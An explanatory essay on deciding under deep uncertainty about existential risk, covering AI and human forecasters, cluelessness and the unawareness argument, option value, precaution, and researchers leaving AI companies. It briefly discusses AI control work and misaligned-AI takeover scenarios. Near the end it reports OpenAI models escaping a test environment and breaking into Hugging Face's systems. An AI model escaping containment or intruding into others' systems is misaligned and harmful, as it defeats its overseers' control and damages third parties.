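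Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, working largely alone and hardly updating their answers, although they usually do better in teams. AI systems may also copy the prediction-market prices given with some questions. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the prices. However, the superforecasters' median had not done so either, so this finding is no reason to prefer them to the best AI system.

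The best AI systems are roughly level with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. They are also much faster. De Neufville (2026) estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

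AI forecasters are less proven on the questions that matter most for existential risk. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that experts still think they are worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a war is if a certain treaty fails. Like people, they have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one. An AI system's estimate of extinction risk would also rely heavily on what people have already written about it, so averaging it with human estimates would count the same arguments twice.

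### Whether short-range skill carries over

Some of the skill of forecasting near-term events probably carries over to long-term questions. Good forecasters look for comparable past events, change their minds in small steps and distinguish a 60% chance from an 80% one. These habits help with any uncertain question, and someone who is badly overconfident about the next year is unlikely to be well calibrated about the next century. A forecasting record is also one of the few measures of judgement that are hard to fake.

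But forecasters build their track records on questions unlike those about extinction. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, mostly asked about events between a month and a year away. Such events usually have precedents, and forecasters learn that things tend to stay the same. That lesson helped on most questions in the 2022 tournament, where predicting no change was hard to beat, but it hurt on questions about AI.

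You can also tell very little from a short record about how well someone judges small probabilities. Suppose fifty unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year. There is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time will score better than one who correctly said 1%. Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes even more questions, and the 2022 dispute was about differences of that kind.

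The best direct evidence on long-range forecasts comes from Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage on border changes, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy had declined towards chance at about five years.

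The results suggest that knowledge of a slow-moving subject can remain useful for decades. This gives the domain experts of 2022 some support, because studying a subject helped in one of the two cases. But several countries already had nuclear weapons in 1988, so the specialists could study how those countries had acquired them. Experts on extinction have no known case of a technological civilisation dying out to study, and AI has not been slow-moving.

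More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The answers will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, but still not forecasts of anything like extinction.

For now, forecasters' records are most useful for individual steps of a model. A biologist could reasonably defer to forecasters with good records on how many laboratories will handle dangerous viruses in 2030, or how often those laboratories will report accidents. The biologist has less reason to defer to them on whether a virus unlike any before it would kill a million people, and should ask for their reasons as well as their numbers.

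## Comparing actions whose effects cannot be foreseen

Models and forecasts cover only the effects somebody has thought to include. If the two biologists publish their method for altering a virus, they may speed up vaccine development or help an attacker, and they can put numbers on both. But publication will also influence which students enter the field, how governments regulate it and eventually who is born. People are clueless about two actions when they have no justified view on which has the better overall consequences, and some writers think everyone is always in this position.

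### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates a harmless form of the problem from a serious one. An example of the harmless form is helping an old lady across the road. Doing so holds up passers-by for a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive, and those children affect which others are born. The effects therefore persist, rather than fading like ripples on a pond as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought they would.

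Unforeseeable effects don't cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units, far more than the one unit gained by helping an old lady, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

Helping someone can still have a higher expected value than not helping, even though its distant effects can't be foreseen. Not helping could lead to the same distant disasters just as easily, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, and only the benefit of the help makes a difference. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no problem.

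Greaves's solution needs some version of the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you have no more evidence that it is red than that it isn't, which suggests a credence of 1/2 that it is red. But if there are ten possible colours, the same reasoning suggests 1/10. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, and that rejecting it altogether would also undermine the statistics of medical trials. She admits that nobody knows exactly what the limits are.

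Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets save young children, but their calculation leaves out the effects on population. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents have. If the world is overpopulated, these effects could be bad enough to outweigh the benefit to the child. Foreign-funded healthcare might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

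The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. An inconclusive debate doesn't justify assigning each view a probability of exactly 50%. In decisions about existential risk, the opposing arguments are usually asymmetrical too. For example, a public warning about engineered viruses would reach both governments and attackers, who would respond to it for different reasons.

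### Imprecise expected values

Someone who can't justify any single credence can use the set of all credences that the evidence doesn't rule out. An action then has a range of expected values, one for each credence in the set.

Suppose the sewage laboratories have a value of +100 if they work as intended and −300 if they mainly help attackers, and the foundation's trustees can't justify choosing any particular credence between 5% and 40% for the second outcome. The expected value then ranges from 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = +80 at 5% to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 at 40%.

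A common rule for comparing such actions is maximality. Under this rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. The table applies the rule with the value of doing nothing set to zero.

| Expected value of the action | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| +2 to +8 | Better |
| −30 to +50 | Not better, worse or equal |
| −29 to +51 (the same action with a bonus of 1) | Still not better, worse or equal |

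If the action in the second row were exactly as good as doing nothing, a bonus of 1 would make it better, but here the bonus would have to be more than 30. On this view, the trustees' evidence doesn't support any one figure, so the range is not a margin of error around a true figure that they would find if they thought for longer.

Two actions can sometimes be compared even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose the foundation can buy the same laboratories from two builders, and one charges 1 unit less. The ranges might be −30 to +50 and −29 to +51, but the cheaper builder is better under every probability. The trustees should therefore choose that builder if they build, and they are clueless only about whether to build.

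Greaves considers a liberal rule, which permits an action unless some alternative is better under every probability assignment, and a restrictive rule, which forbids an action if any alternative is better under at least one. The liberal rule permits both building and not building, and the restrictive rule forbids both. Neither rule explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable, since people happily pick at random between equally good options. She prefers a third rule, under which there is no fact about whether building is permissible, but she isn't sure the discomfort is rational.

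### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that all far-reaching actions have ranges like −30 to +50. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, bases this on unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes at all. He also uses the word for outcomes that people have thought of only in vague terms. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it with three premises:

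1. Normative: to justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good.
2. Conceptual: if people's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect their ideal selves to rank A above B, below B or level with it.
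3. Empirical: people's understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

The conclusion is that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. People may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

The empirical premise needs the most support. The hypothesis that a misaligned superintelligence takes over, for example, covers a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and another in which it leaves humans 1% of the space it could have colonised. DiGiovanni gives these futures weights of 80% and 20% in one probability distribution and 20% and 80% in another, and finds no reason to prefer either distribution. If the futures were worth 0 and 10, the expected value of a takeover would be 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second. The hypothesis also covers many other futures.

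People can't assume that the outcomes nobody has thought of resemble the known ones, because they tend to notice possibilities that interest them, that come up in conversation or that justify what they already want to do. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of AI systems learns that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. It is unclear whether the campaigner should now expect more undiscovered harms, or how many more. Past reversals of promising plans suggest that there will be others, but not whether those will count for or against a plan.

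DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He guesses that work on AI control could change the probability of a lasting AI takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points, with an increase possible because the work might make AI companies complacent. He guesses that it could change the probability of lasting rule by relatively benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1 points. If such rule were worth 100 and every other future 0, the work would be worth between −0.5 and +1. He is also unsure whether a human future would be better than an AI takeover, because each could take many forms.

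He says that he pulled these numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because no evidence supports narrower ranges. However, the argument needs a reason to include negative figures, not just the lack of a reason to exclude them. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Someone who agrees with them can accept the first two premises and still have an impartial reason to fund the work.

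### Replies to the normative premise

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited critiques of the argument in 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the forum received 76 essays. The judges were the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own work and credits Clifton with key parts of it. The judges' comments on particular essays are more informative.

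In one reply to the normative premise, Thorstad and Mogensen argue that people can compare actions by heuristics instead of expected value, for example by choosing a plan that does acceptably well in the widest range of scenarios. DiGiovanni answers that a heuristic justifies an impartial preference only if there is reason to believe that it tracks overall consequences. A doctor can check a rule of thumb against past patients, but nobody has a record of how plans turned out after a thousand years. DiGiovanni's answer is good against anyone who offers the heuristic as evidence about consequences, but weaker against someone who thinks that doing acceptably well in many scenarios is itself the right standard when people can't calculate expected values.

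Another reply, the money-pump argument, is that people who leave actions unranked can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers A with an extra dollar to A alone, but can't rank either against B. They start with A and the dollar, swap both for B, then swap B for A alone. They have lost a dollar through trades that each seemed permissible. DiGiovanni answers that this assumes people should judge each choice only by the options still ahead of them. Someone who remembers giving up A and a dollar can refuse to accept A alone. This avoids the loss, but it makes the right choice depend on offers that have expired, which defenders of the argument find irrational.

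The winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), disputes both the normative premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose people are so clueless about some claim X that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. One bet saves 100 people if X is true, another saves 100 people if X is false, and a third option saves one person for certain. Neither bet beats the certain rescue under every probability. If X has a probability of 0.5%, for example, the first bet saves only half a person in expectation. The normative premise then implies that there is no impartial reason to prefer either bet to saving one person. But whatever the probability, at least one of the bets saves 50 people or more in expectation, and Thornley thinks it would be plainly wrong to save just one.

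Now add a fair coin. Someone who takes the first bet on heads and the second on tails saves 50 people in expectation whatever the probability p of X, because

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50.

This beats saving one person under every probability. Even if all three premises are true, then, people can sometimes justify an impartial preference.

Real examples are harder to find. Thornley argued that giving exactly $5 to a certain charity could never be the best option, since no amount of reflection would show that it was better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A commenter pointed out that it might be equally as good as those options, and Thornley agreed that the test didn't work. He still recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under some probability one could reasonably hold, such as one's best guess. Clifton objected that such an action may be terrible under another. For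 example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best under another. Thornley's coin example refutes the conclusion that no action is ever better than another, but it doesn't help an employee choose between these two.

### Replies to the conceptual premise

Many people would answer the conceptual premise by acting on their best guess, since anyone forced to give a number could give one. DiGiovanni replies that he objects to a precise figure because it is arbitrary, not because it is uncomfortable to produce. The trustees' plan is worth +20 if the chance that their laboratories would help attackers is 20%, and −20 if it is 30%. If they have no more reason to say 20% than 30%, their verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice.

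The philosopher Adam Elga argues that perfect rationality nevertheless requires precise credences. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a summary of his case, describes the argument as a challenge to find an acceptable decision rule for people without precise credences. In Elga's example, someone is offered two bets on a claim H, one soon after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the person's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, the first bet is worth between −$5 and +$12.50 and the second between −$7.50 and +$10. Maximality allows them to refuse each bet and so miss the guaranteed $5. They can avoid this by considering the bets as a pair, as in the money pump. This works for two bets, but a philanthropist would have to consider a lifetime of decisions together.

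Lewis, the defender of epistemic modesty, makes a more practical case for best guesses. He argues that precise credences lead to better decisions, and that since even snap forecasts of political events do better than chance, guesses about which actions do more good should too. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can say which decisions were better in the long run without already assuming some way to weigh their consequences. He also doubts that accurate forecasts of wars and elections are much evidence for the accuracy of intuitions about the whole future, which may reflect what people find interesting or comforting. A guess that was right 51% of the time on choices with equal stakes would be worth following, but Lewis and DiGiovanni disagree about whether anyone has evidence that their guesses are that accurate.

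In the prize-winning essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) accepts imprecise credences but rejects maximality. In Vinding's example, a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. The effect of intervening ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under maximality, that possible extra nanosecond is enough to make intervening no better than doing nothing. Slight evidence ruling it out would be enough to make intervening better.

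Vinding proposes that one action can be better than another to some degree. One of his illustrative measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. An action worth −30 to +50 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 40, so it scores 10/40 = 0.25 against doing nothing. A bonus of 1 raises the score to 11/40, or about 0.28, so even a small improvement affects the comparison.

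Clifton pointed out that adding the same background event to both actions can reverse their ranking under this measure. Vinding gives an example with four probabilities, under which A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The ranges are −1 to 1 for A and −2 to 0 for B, so A scores higher. If an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under those probabilities will happen whichever action is chosen, the ranges become −2 to 0 for A and −1 to 1 for B, so B scores higher. Vinding thinks the reversal may be acceptable and that other graded measures may avoid it.

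DiGiovanni's objection is more damaging. If people are as unaware as he believes, they can't say whether the range is −30 to +50 or −50 to +30, the second of which scores −0.25. *A note against the maximality rule* describes someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk between 45% and 65%. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the midpoint of 55% favours a pause, but relying on it requires a reason for the range to end at 65% rather than 55%. Vinding has shown that maximality discards information when people know roughly where a range ends. Whether they know this about the long-run future is part of the empirical premise.

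### Replies to the empirical premise

MacAskill replies that unknown effects cancel out. Any action might do great harm in some way nobody has imagined, but it might equally do great good, so people can decide based on the effects they can estimate. This extends Greaves's answer to simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. People also learn about the remaining unknown effects whenever they discover a new one. If the sewage laboratories turn out to help attackers in one unexpected way, that may be evidence of other unexpected harms, so the trustees can't keep assuming that the remaining unknown effects cancel out.

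He is right that exact balance needs an argument, but so do the wide ranges he puts in its place. A newly discovered harm gives the trustees some reason to be more pessimistic, and it takes a further argument to show that they can't tell even roughly how much more. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, one of the shortlisted essays, suggests treating unawareness as a limit on calculation. People often have the relevant facts but haven't combined them, so hearing a new argument is like receiving the result of a calculation they hadn't done. If so, they could study how much their estimates usually move after more thought, and use that to limit the range. This would be most useful where someone has kept a record of earlier estimates.

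The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that people also manage ordinary decisions well despite vague models and unforeseen effects. Greaves raises the same difficulty for her own account. Someone deciding whether to take a job, have a child or give up caffeine may have good reasons on both sides and no standard way of weighing them. Most people cope, and being paralysed every time would seem unhealthy. She infers that philanthropists' discomfort may be equally excessive, or that her three conditions don't explain it.

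DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree. People choosing a job understand fairly well how it will affect their income and family, and have seen how similar choices turned out. Their understanding is too coarse only when the verdict depends on how they arbitrarily fill in missing details. This explains how people can succeed at local goals, but it doesn't show that they choose the job with the best effects on the whole future. He thinks they have no idea which job that is.

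The hard cases are in between. A government might want a stockpile of masks that would matter for about ten years, during which AI could change the world in unfamiliar ways. Nobody can measure whether the government's understanding is too coarse for this decision, so two people who accept the whole argument could still disagree about the masks.

Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a reply that does not dispute the argument's premises. If the argument is right, it gives no reason to choose one action over another, so people lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. The reply's weakness, as Crisford acknowledges, is that people have other reasons to act. For example, if the impartial case for a plan for the long-term future disappears, an employee who would have to deceive a regulator to carry it out has a reason not to.

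### Tarsney's model of fading predictability

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a more optimistic assumption, that people know whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. He asks how quickly its effects would have to become unpredictable for people to do better by focusing on the near term.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, but by only p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately cautious estimate. Later events could wipe out even this small difference. Humanity might survive one threat only to die out from another, or it might die out and another intelligent species might take its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year,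 the difference lasts for t years with probability e^(−rt). The expected gain is therefore

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where V(t) is the value of civilisation in year t.

If civilisation stays the same size, the gain is pV/r, where r is the yearly rate at which the difference made by the work fades. With V at about six billion years of healthy life per year, the gain reaches 10,000 when r is 0.000000012, so work on existential risk is the better choice only if the difference it makes has a half-life of more than about 58 million years. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a steady speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and the threshold for r rises to about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. This is a half-life of about 5,100 years. The constant extinction risk of 20% per century in Thorstad's example is still too high, because as a yearly rate it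 is about 17 times this threshold.

Uncertainty about r favours the long term. In the space-settlement version, the gain is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the gain about 10,000 times larger. If someone assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to r being a tenth of the threshold, that possibility alone gives the long-term option ten times the expected value of public health. Tarsney concludes that the case for the long term looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

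The model doesn't resolve DiGiovanni's argument, because it assumes that p is positive. Suppose the $1 million could change humanity's chance of survival by anything from −1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to +2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At Tarsney's threshold, the result would range from a loss of 5,000 years of healthy life to a gain of 10,000. If the effects lasted longer, the possible loss and gain would both be larger, and it would be just as unclear which to expect.

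### Ways to act anyway

In a 2014 talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom suggested some partial remedies for people who can't tell which actions help. One is to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, instead of pursuing a specific goal that a later argument might reverse. He puts more emphasis on the tendency to use powers well than on gaining more of them. Vinding similarly favours doing research and building up flexible resources, which would let people act on considerations they discover later. He sees our unawareness of such considerations as a reason for this plan.

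DiGiovanni objects, in the comments on that essay, that building capacity also has side effects. An institute for wiser decisions might train people who go on to speed up AI, or strengthen one government at a critical moment. Suppose a future decision will be worth +100 if people get it right and −100 if they get it wrong, and the institute raises their chance of getting it right from 50% to 60%. That is a gain of 20. If the side effects could be worth anything from −50 to +50, the total runs from −30 to +70, and the trustees can't rank the institute against doing nothing. Capacity-building avoids this objection only if they can show that the side effects are smaller than the gain. This seems easier to show for a small research project than for a movement that recruits thousands of people, though the research project may also produce a smaller gain.

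Bostrom also suggests giving more weight to nearer and more convenient goals. People who care especially about those now alive can do this consistently. Much work on existential risk would still be worthwhile for them, since preventing a pandemic would save people alive today. But impartial altruists can't avoid the argument by choosing nearer projects, because bednets were Greaves's original example of complex cluelessness. They have to reject the normative premise and set aside the consequences they are clueless about.

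The prize-winning essay *Bottom-up bracketing* defends a way to compare actions whose effects cannot be foreseen. As Aldred and Tremlett report, the method is to consider how a choice affects each person separately, ignore everyone for whom the effect is unclear, and add up the rest. If a treatment clearly helps one patient and its effects on everyone else are unclear, the method favors the treatment. DiGiovanni liked the focus on individuals but doubted that the method would give much guidance, because a donation for bednets also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Mogensen pointed out that the answer can depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet. The method does let someone who accepts its moral starting point compare these actions, but only if few future people clearly gain or lose from the choice.

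The third remedy is for uncertainty about morality itself. In Bostrom's "moral parliament", each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do. Someone might give 60 seats to impartial altruism and 40 to a theory based on duties such as honesty. In a majority vote, the altruist delegates would win every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives the altruist delegates a reason to make concessions. They might agree never to deceive a regulator in return for the other delegates' support on funding.

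The parliament has no rule for how the 60 delegates should vote when they can't rank the options. If they abstain, the delegates for the theory of duties decide the vote, even though they hold a minority of the seats. If they vote for their best guess, they bring back the arbitrary number that DiGiovanni objects to. Clifton's comments on Thornley's essay favour something closer to abstention. In Clifton's example, common-sense morality strongly supports one action, while impartial altruism supports two others, each of which is best under one probability and terrible under another. Clifton thinks the common-sense action should at least be permissible, and Thornley agrees that it can be, once people take moral uncertainty into account.

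People can therefore use the parliament to decide without refuting the unawareness argument. If the biologists can't tell whether publishing would make the long-run future better or worse, their duties to colleagues and to people near the laboratory can settle whether to publish. Those duties may also conflict, but people have had much more practice at weighing them.

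## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Biologists who conclude that they should publish a method for altering a virus still have to decide when. Bostrom ended his 2014 talk with a list of tentative advice, and the first item was "Don't act precipitously, particularly in ways that are irrevocable." The second was to invest in more analysis. He gave no calculation for either, but they belong together, because waiting does little good if people learn nothing in the meantime.

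### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why irreversibility should matter even to someone who isn't averse to risk. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now, or decide in ten years. If it compares only the average costs and benefits of the dam, it overlooks the fact that it can still build the dam after waiting but can't get the valley back after flooding it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

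Suppose the biologists' uneasy colleagues have lowered their confidence in publishing from 90% to 60%. Publication is worth +100 if it mainly helps vaccine makers and −100 if it mainly helps attackers, so publishing now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20.

They could instead ask outside specialists to spend a year studying who would use the method. The delay cuts the possible gain to 90, because vaccine work starts later, and the specialists reach the right verdict 80% of the time. If the biologists publish only after a favourable verdict, waiting is worth

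0.6 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = +35.2.

If they waited a year and published regardless of the verdict, the expected value would be 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 14. The delay lowers the expected value by 6, and the chance to drop the plan raises it by 21.2.

If the gain after the delay is G, waiting is worth 0.48G − 8. This equals 20, the value of acting now, when G is about 58, so acting now is better if the delay reduces the gain by more than about 42%. Acting now is also better if the specialists are right less than about 64% of the time.

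Multiplying all the payoffs by a million changes neither threshold, so high stakes alone are no reason to wait. The thresholds do change if the possible harm becomes much larger relative to the possible gain. If publication could do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a favourable verdict from these specialists wouldn't justify publishing, because they would have to be right more than 88% of the time.

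The choice also depends on how confident the biologists are. If they had remained 90% confident, they should have published at once, because even an unfavourable verdict would have left them 69% confident and still in favour of publishing. With the original payoffs, waiting for the specialists is the best choice only if the biologists' confidence is between about 22% and 74%.

### What to check before waiting

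Four questions follow from the calculation: whether the act can be undone, whether anybody will learn anything useful in the meantime, whether the opportunity could close, and whether doing nothing would also have effects that can't be undone. The table shows how the answers change the example.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 35.2 |
| The biologists can undo the act after a year | 38 | 35.2 |
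| The specialists never report | 20 | 14 |
| The specialists are always right | 20 | 54 |
| There is a 50% chance that the opportunity closes | 20 | 17.6 |
| Waiting brings an 8% chance of a separate loss of 200 | 20 | 19.2 |

The second row assumes that a tenth of the good or harm happens in the first year, and that the biologists can then prevent the rest for free if the verdict is unfavourable. Nobody can take back a published method, but a funder can decline to renew a grant. Many decisions also have a version that is easier to undo, such as funding one sewage laboratory before funding twenty.

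Sometimes people can learn only by acting. A government can't find out how a new inspectorate performs by postponing it, so a small trial is usually better than waiting or going ahead in full. Waiting can also close off options. Biologists who have found a risky method may lose the chance to warn vaccine makers if they wait and a less careful laboratory publishes it first. A government can't recover the money it spends on a stockpile of masks, but if it doesn't buy one, it may have no masks when a pandemic starts.

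### Precaution and its price

These calculations need probabilities, and people under deep uncertainty can't justify any. Precautionary rules are meant for this situation. They require people to guard against a serious harm before they have proof it will happen, but the rules still need some limit on how much to give up for safety.

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, describes a price of precaution, which includes the direct cost of investigating a danger, any new risks the investigation creates, and the benefits people lose in the meantime. For example, a new agricultural biotechnology might reduce the use of pesticides but have unknown effects on ecosystems. If regulators study it for some years first, farmers will keep using more pesticide during those years. Munthe thinks regulators have to weigh both the additional pesticide use and the unknown effects, and that neither is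 decisive on its own.

Institutions usually follow a fixed procedure to decide when they have enough evidence to act. A drug regulator, for example, requires certain kinds of evidence, and nobody has to prove that its threshold is exactly right. Munthe argues that this doesn't work for existential risks, because it is hard to claim that reaching a decision matters more than being sure about something that could end humanity. Each further study then seems justified, and a single risk could absorb all the available time and money.

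Munthe compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to attend mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that existential risks have better evidence behind them than religious doctrines do. Munthe answers that this requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and that setting the threshold raises the original question of how much to spend on finding out. Munthe also suggests asking whether any available option is good enough. If one is, people should be willing to give up much more to avoid riskier ones, but they may not need to keep searching for something safer. This helps with decisions about a new crop, but less with decisions about advanced AI, where people disagree about whether any option is good enough.

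As a simpler limit, the option value calculation suggests paying for a study only if it could change the decision and would be worth more than it costs. But someone who can't put even a rough probability on the danger can't work out what a study is worth.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a way to choose a plan without relying on a single set of probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation did much to develop it for problems such as long-term water supply. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of scenarios and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in many scenarios, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

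The biologists could do a small version by hand. They might compare publishing the method, sharing it only with vetted vaccine makers, and withholding it. The values here are invented.

| Plan | Mostly useful to vaccine makers | Mostly useful to attackers | Another laboratory publishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Share with vetted vaccine makers | +60 | −20 | +10 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −10 |

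A strict precautionary rule, which picks the plan with the least bad worst case, favours withholding. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in that scenario. Sharing has a regret of at most 40, while publishing and withholding can each reach 100, so this rule favours sharing. Publishing has the highest expected value only if the method is more than twice as likely to mainly help vaccine makers as to mainly help attackers.

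Now suppose that withholding would cause 30 units of harm if another laboratory published, because vaccine makers would have had no warning. The strict precautionary rule then also favours sharing. Munthe insists that a precautionary rule must count the status quo as an option with harms of its own. Someone who ignores those harms will always conclude that doing nothing is safest.

Sharing looks robust partly because someone thought of that option and partly because of which scenarios the table includes. If a vetted company might leak the method, the −20 could be much too optimistic. Testing a plan under thousands of scenarios doesn't help if they all leave out the same possibility. Preferring tolerable results can also rule out a gamble that is the only way to avoid a disaster.

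### The dispute over leaving AI companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build it themselves because no one else would act responsibly. He argued that accepting the race should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. He thought there was one, because recent accidents had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

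A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged everyone at the leading companies who truly prioritises safety to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", especially access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release.

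Many of those who stay are just as worried. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hall also interviewed people who read the evidence differently. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits regards such incidents as mostly security failures that better practices could address. If he is right, there may be more time to decide. But Coxon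 and Hubinger disagree about what to do despite sharing the same fear.

The fullest case for working inside a company came before the dispute. In November 2025 Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He thought this kind of technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan. But he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because a leading company can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models, setting norms for the industry and revealing evidence of danger. He also thought he could do good there even if the company did harm overall, though someone who joins a harmful institution should by default expect to strengthen it. One reader commented that the post read like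 a full justification for not taking the job.

#### Which choice keeps options open?

Staying looks easier to undo than resigning, because an employee who stays can still resign next month, while one who resigns may never be rehired. Resigning can also mean losing equity. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his would have vested. Halberstadt (2026) adds in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that resigning carries more weight than never having applied, particularly if several employees resign together, and recommends that people publish their red lines before they join.

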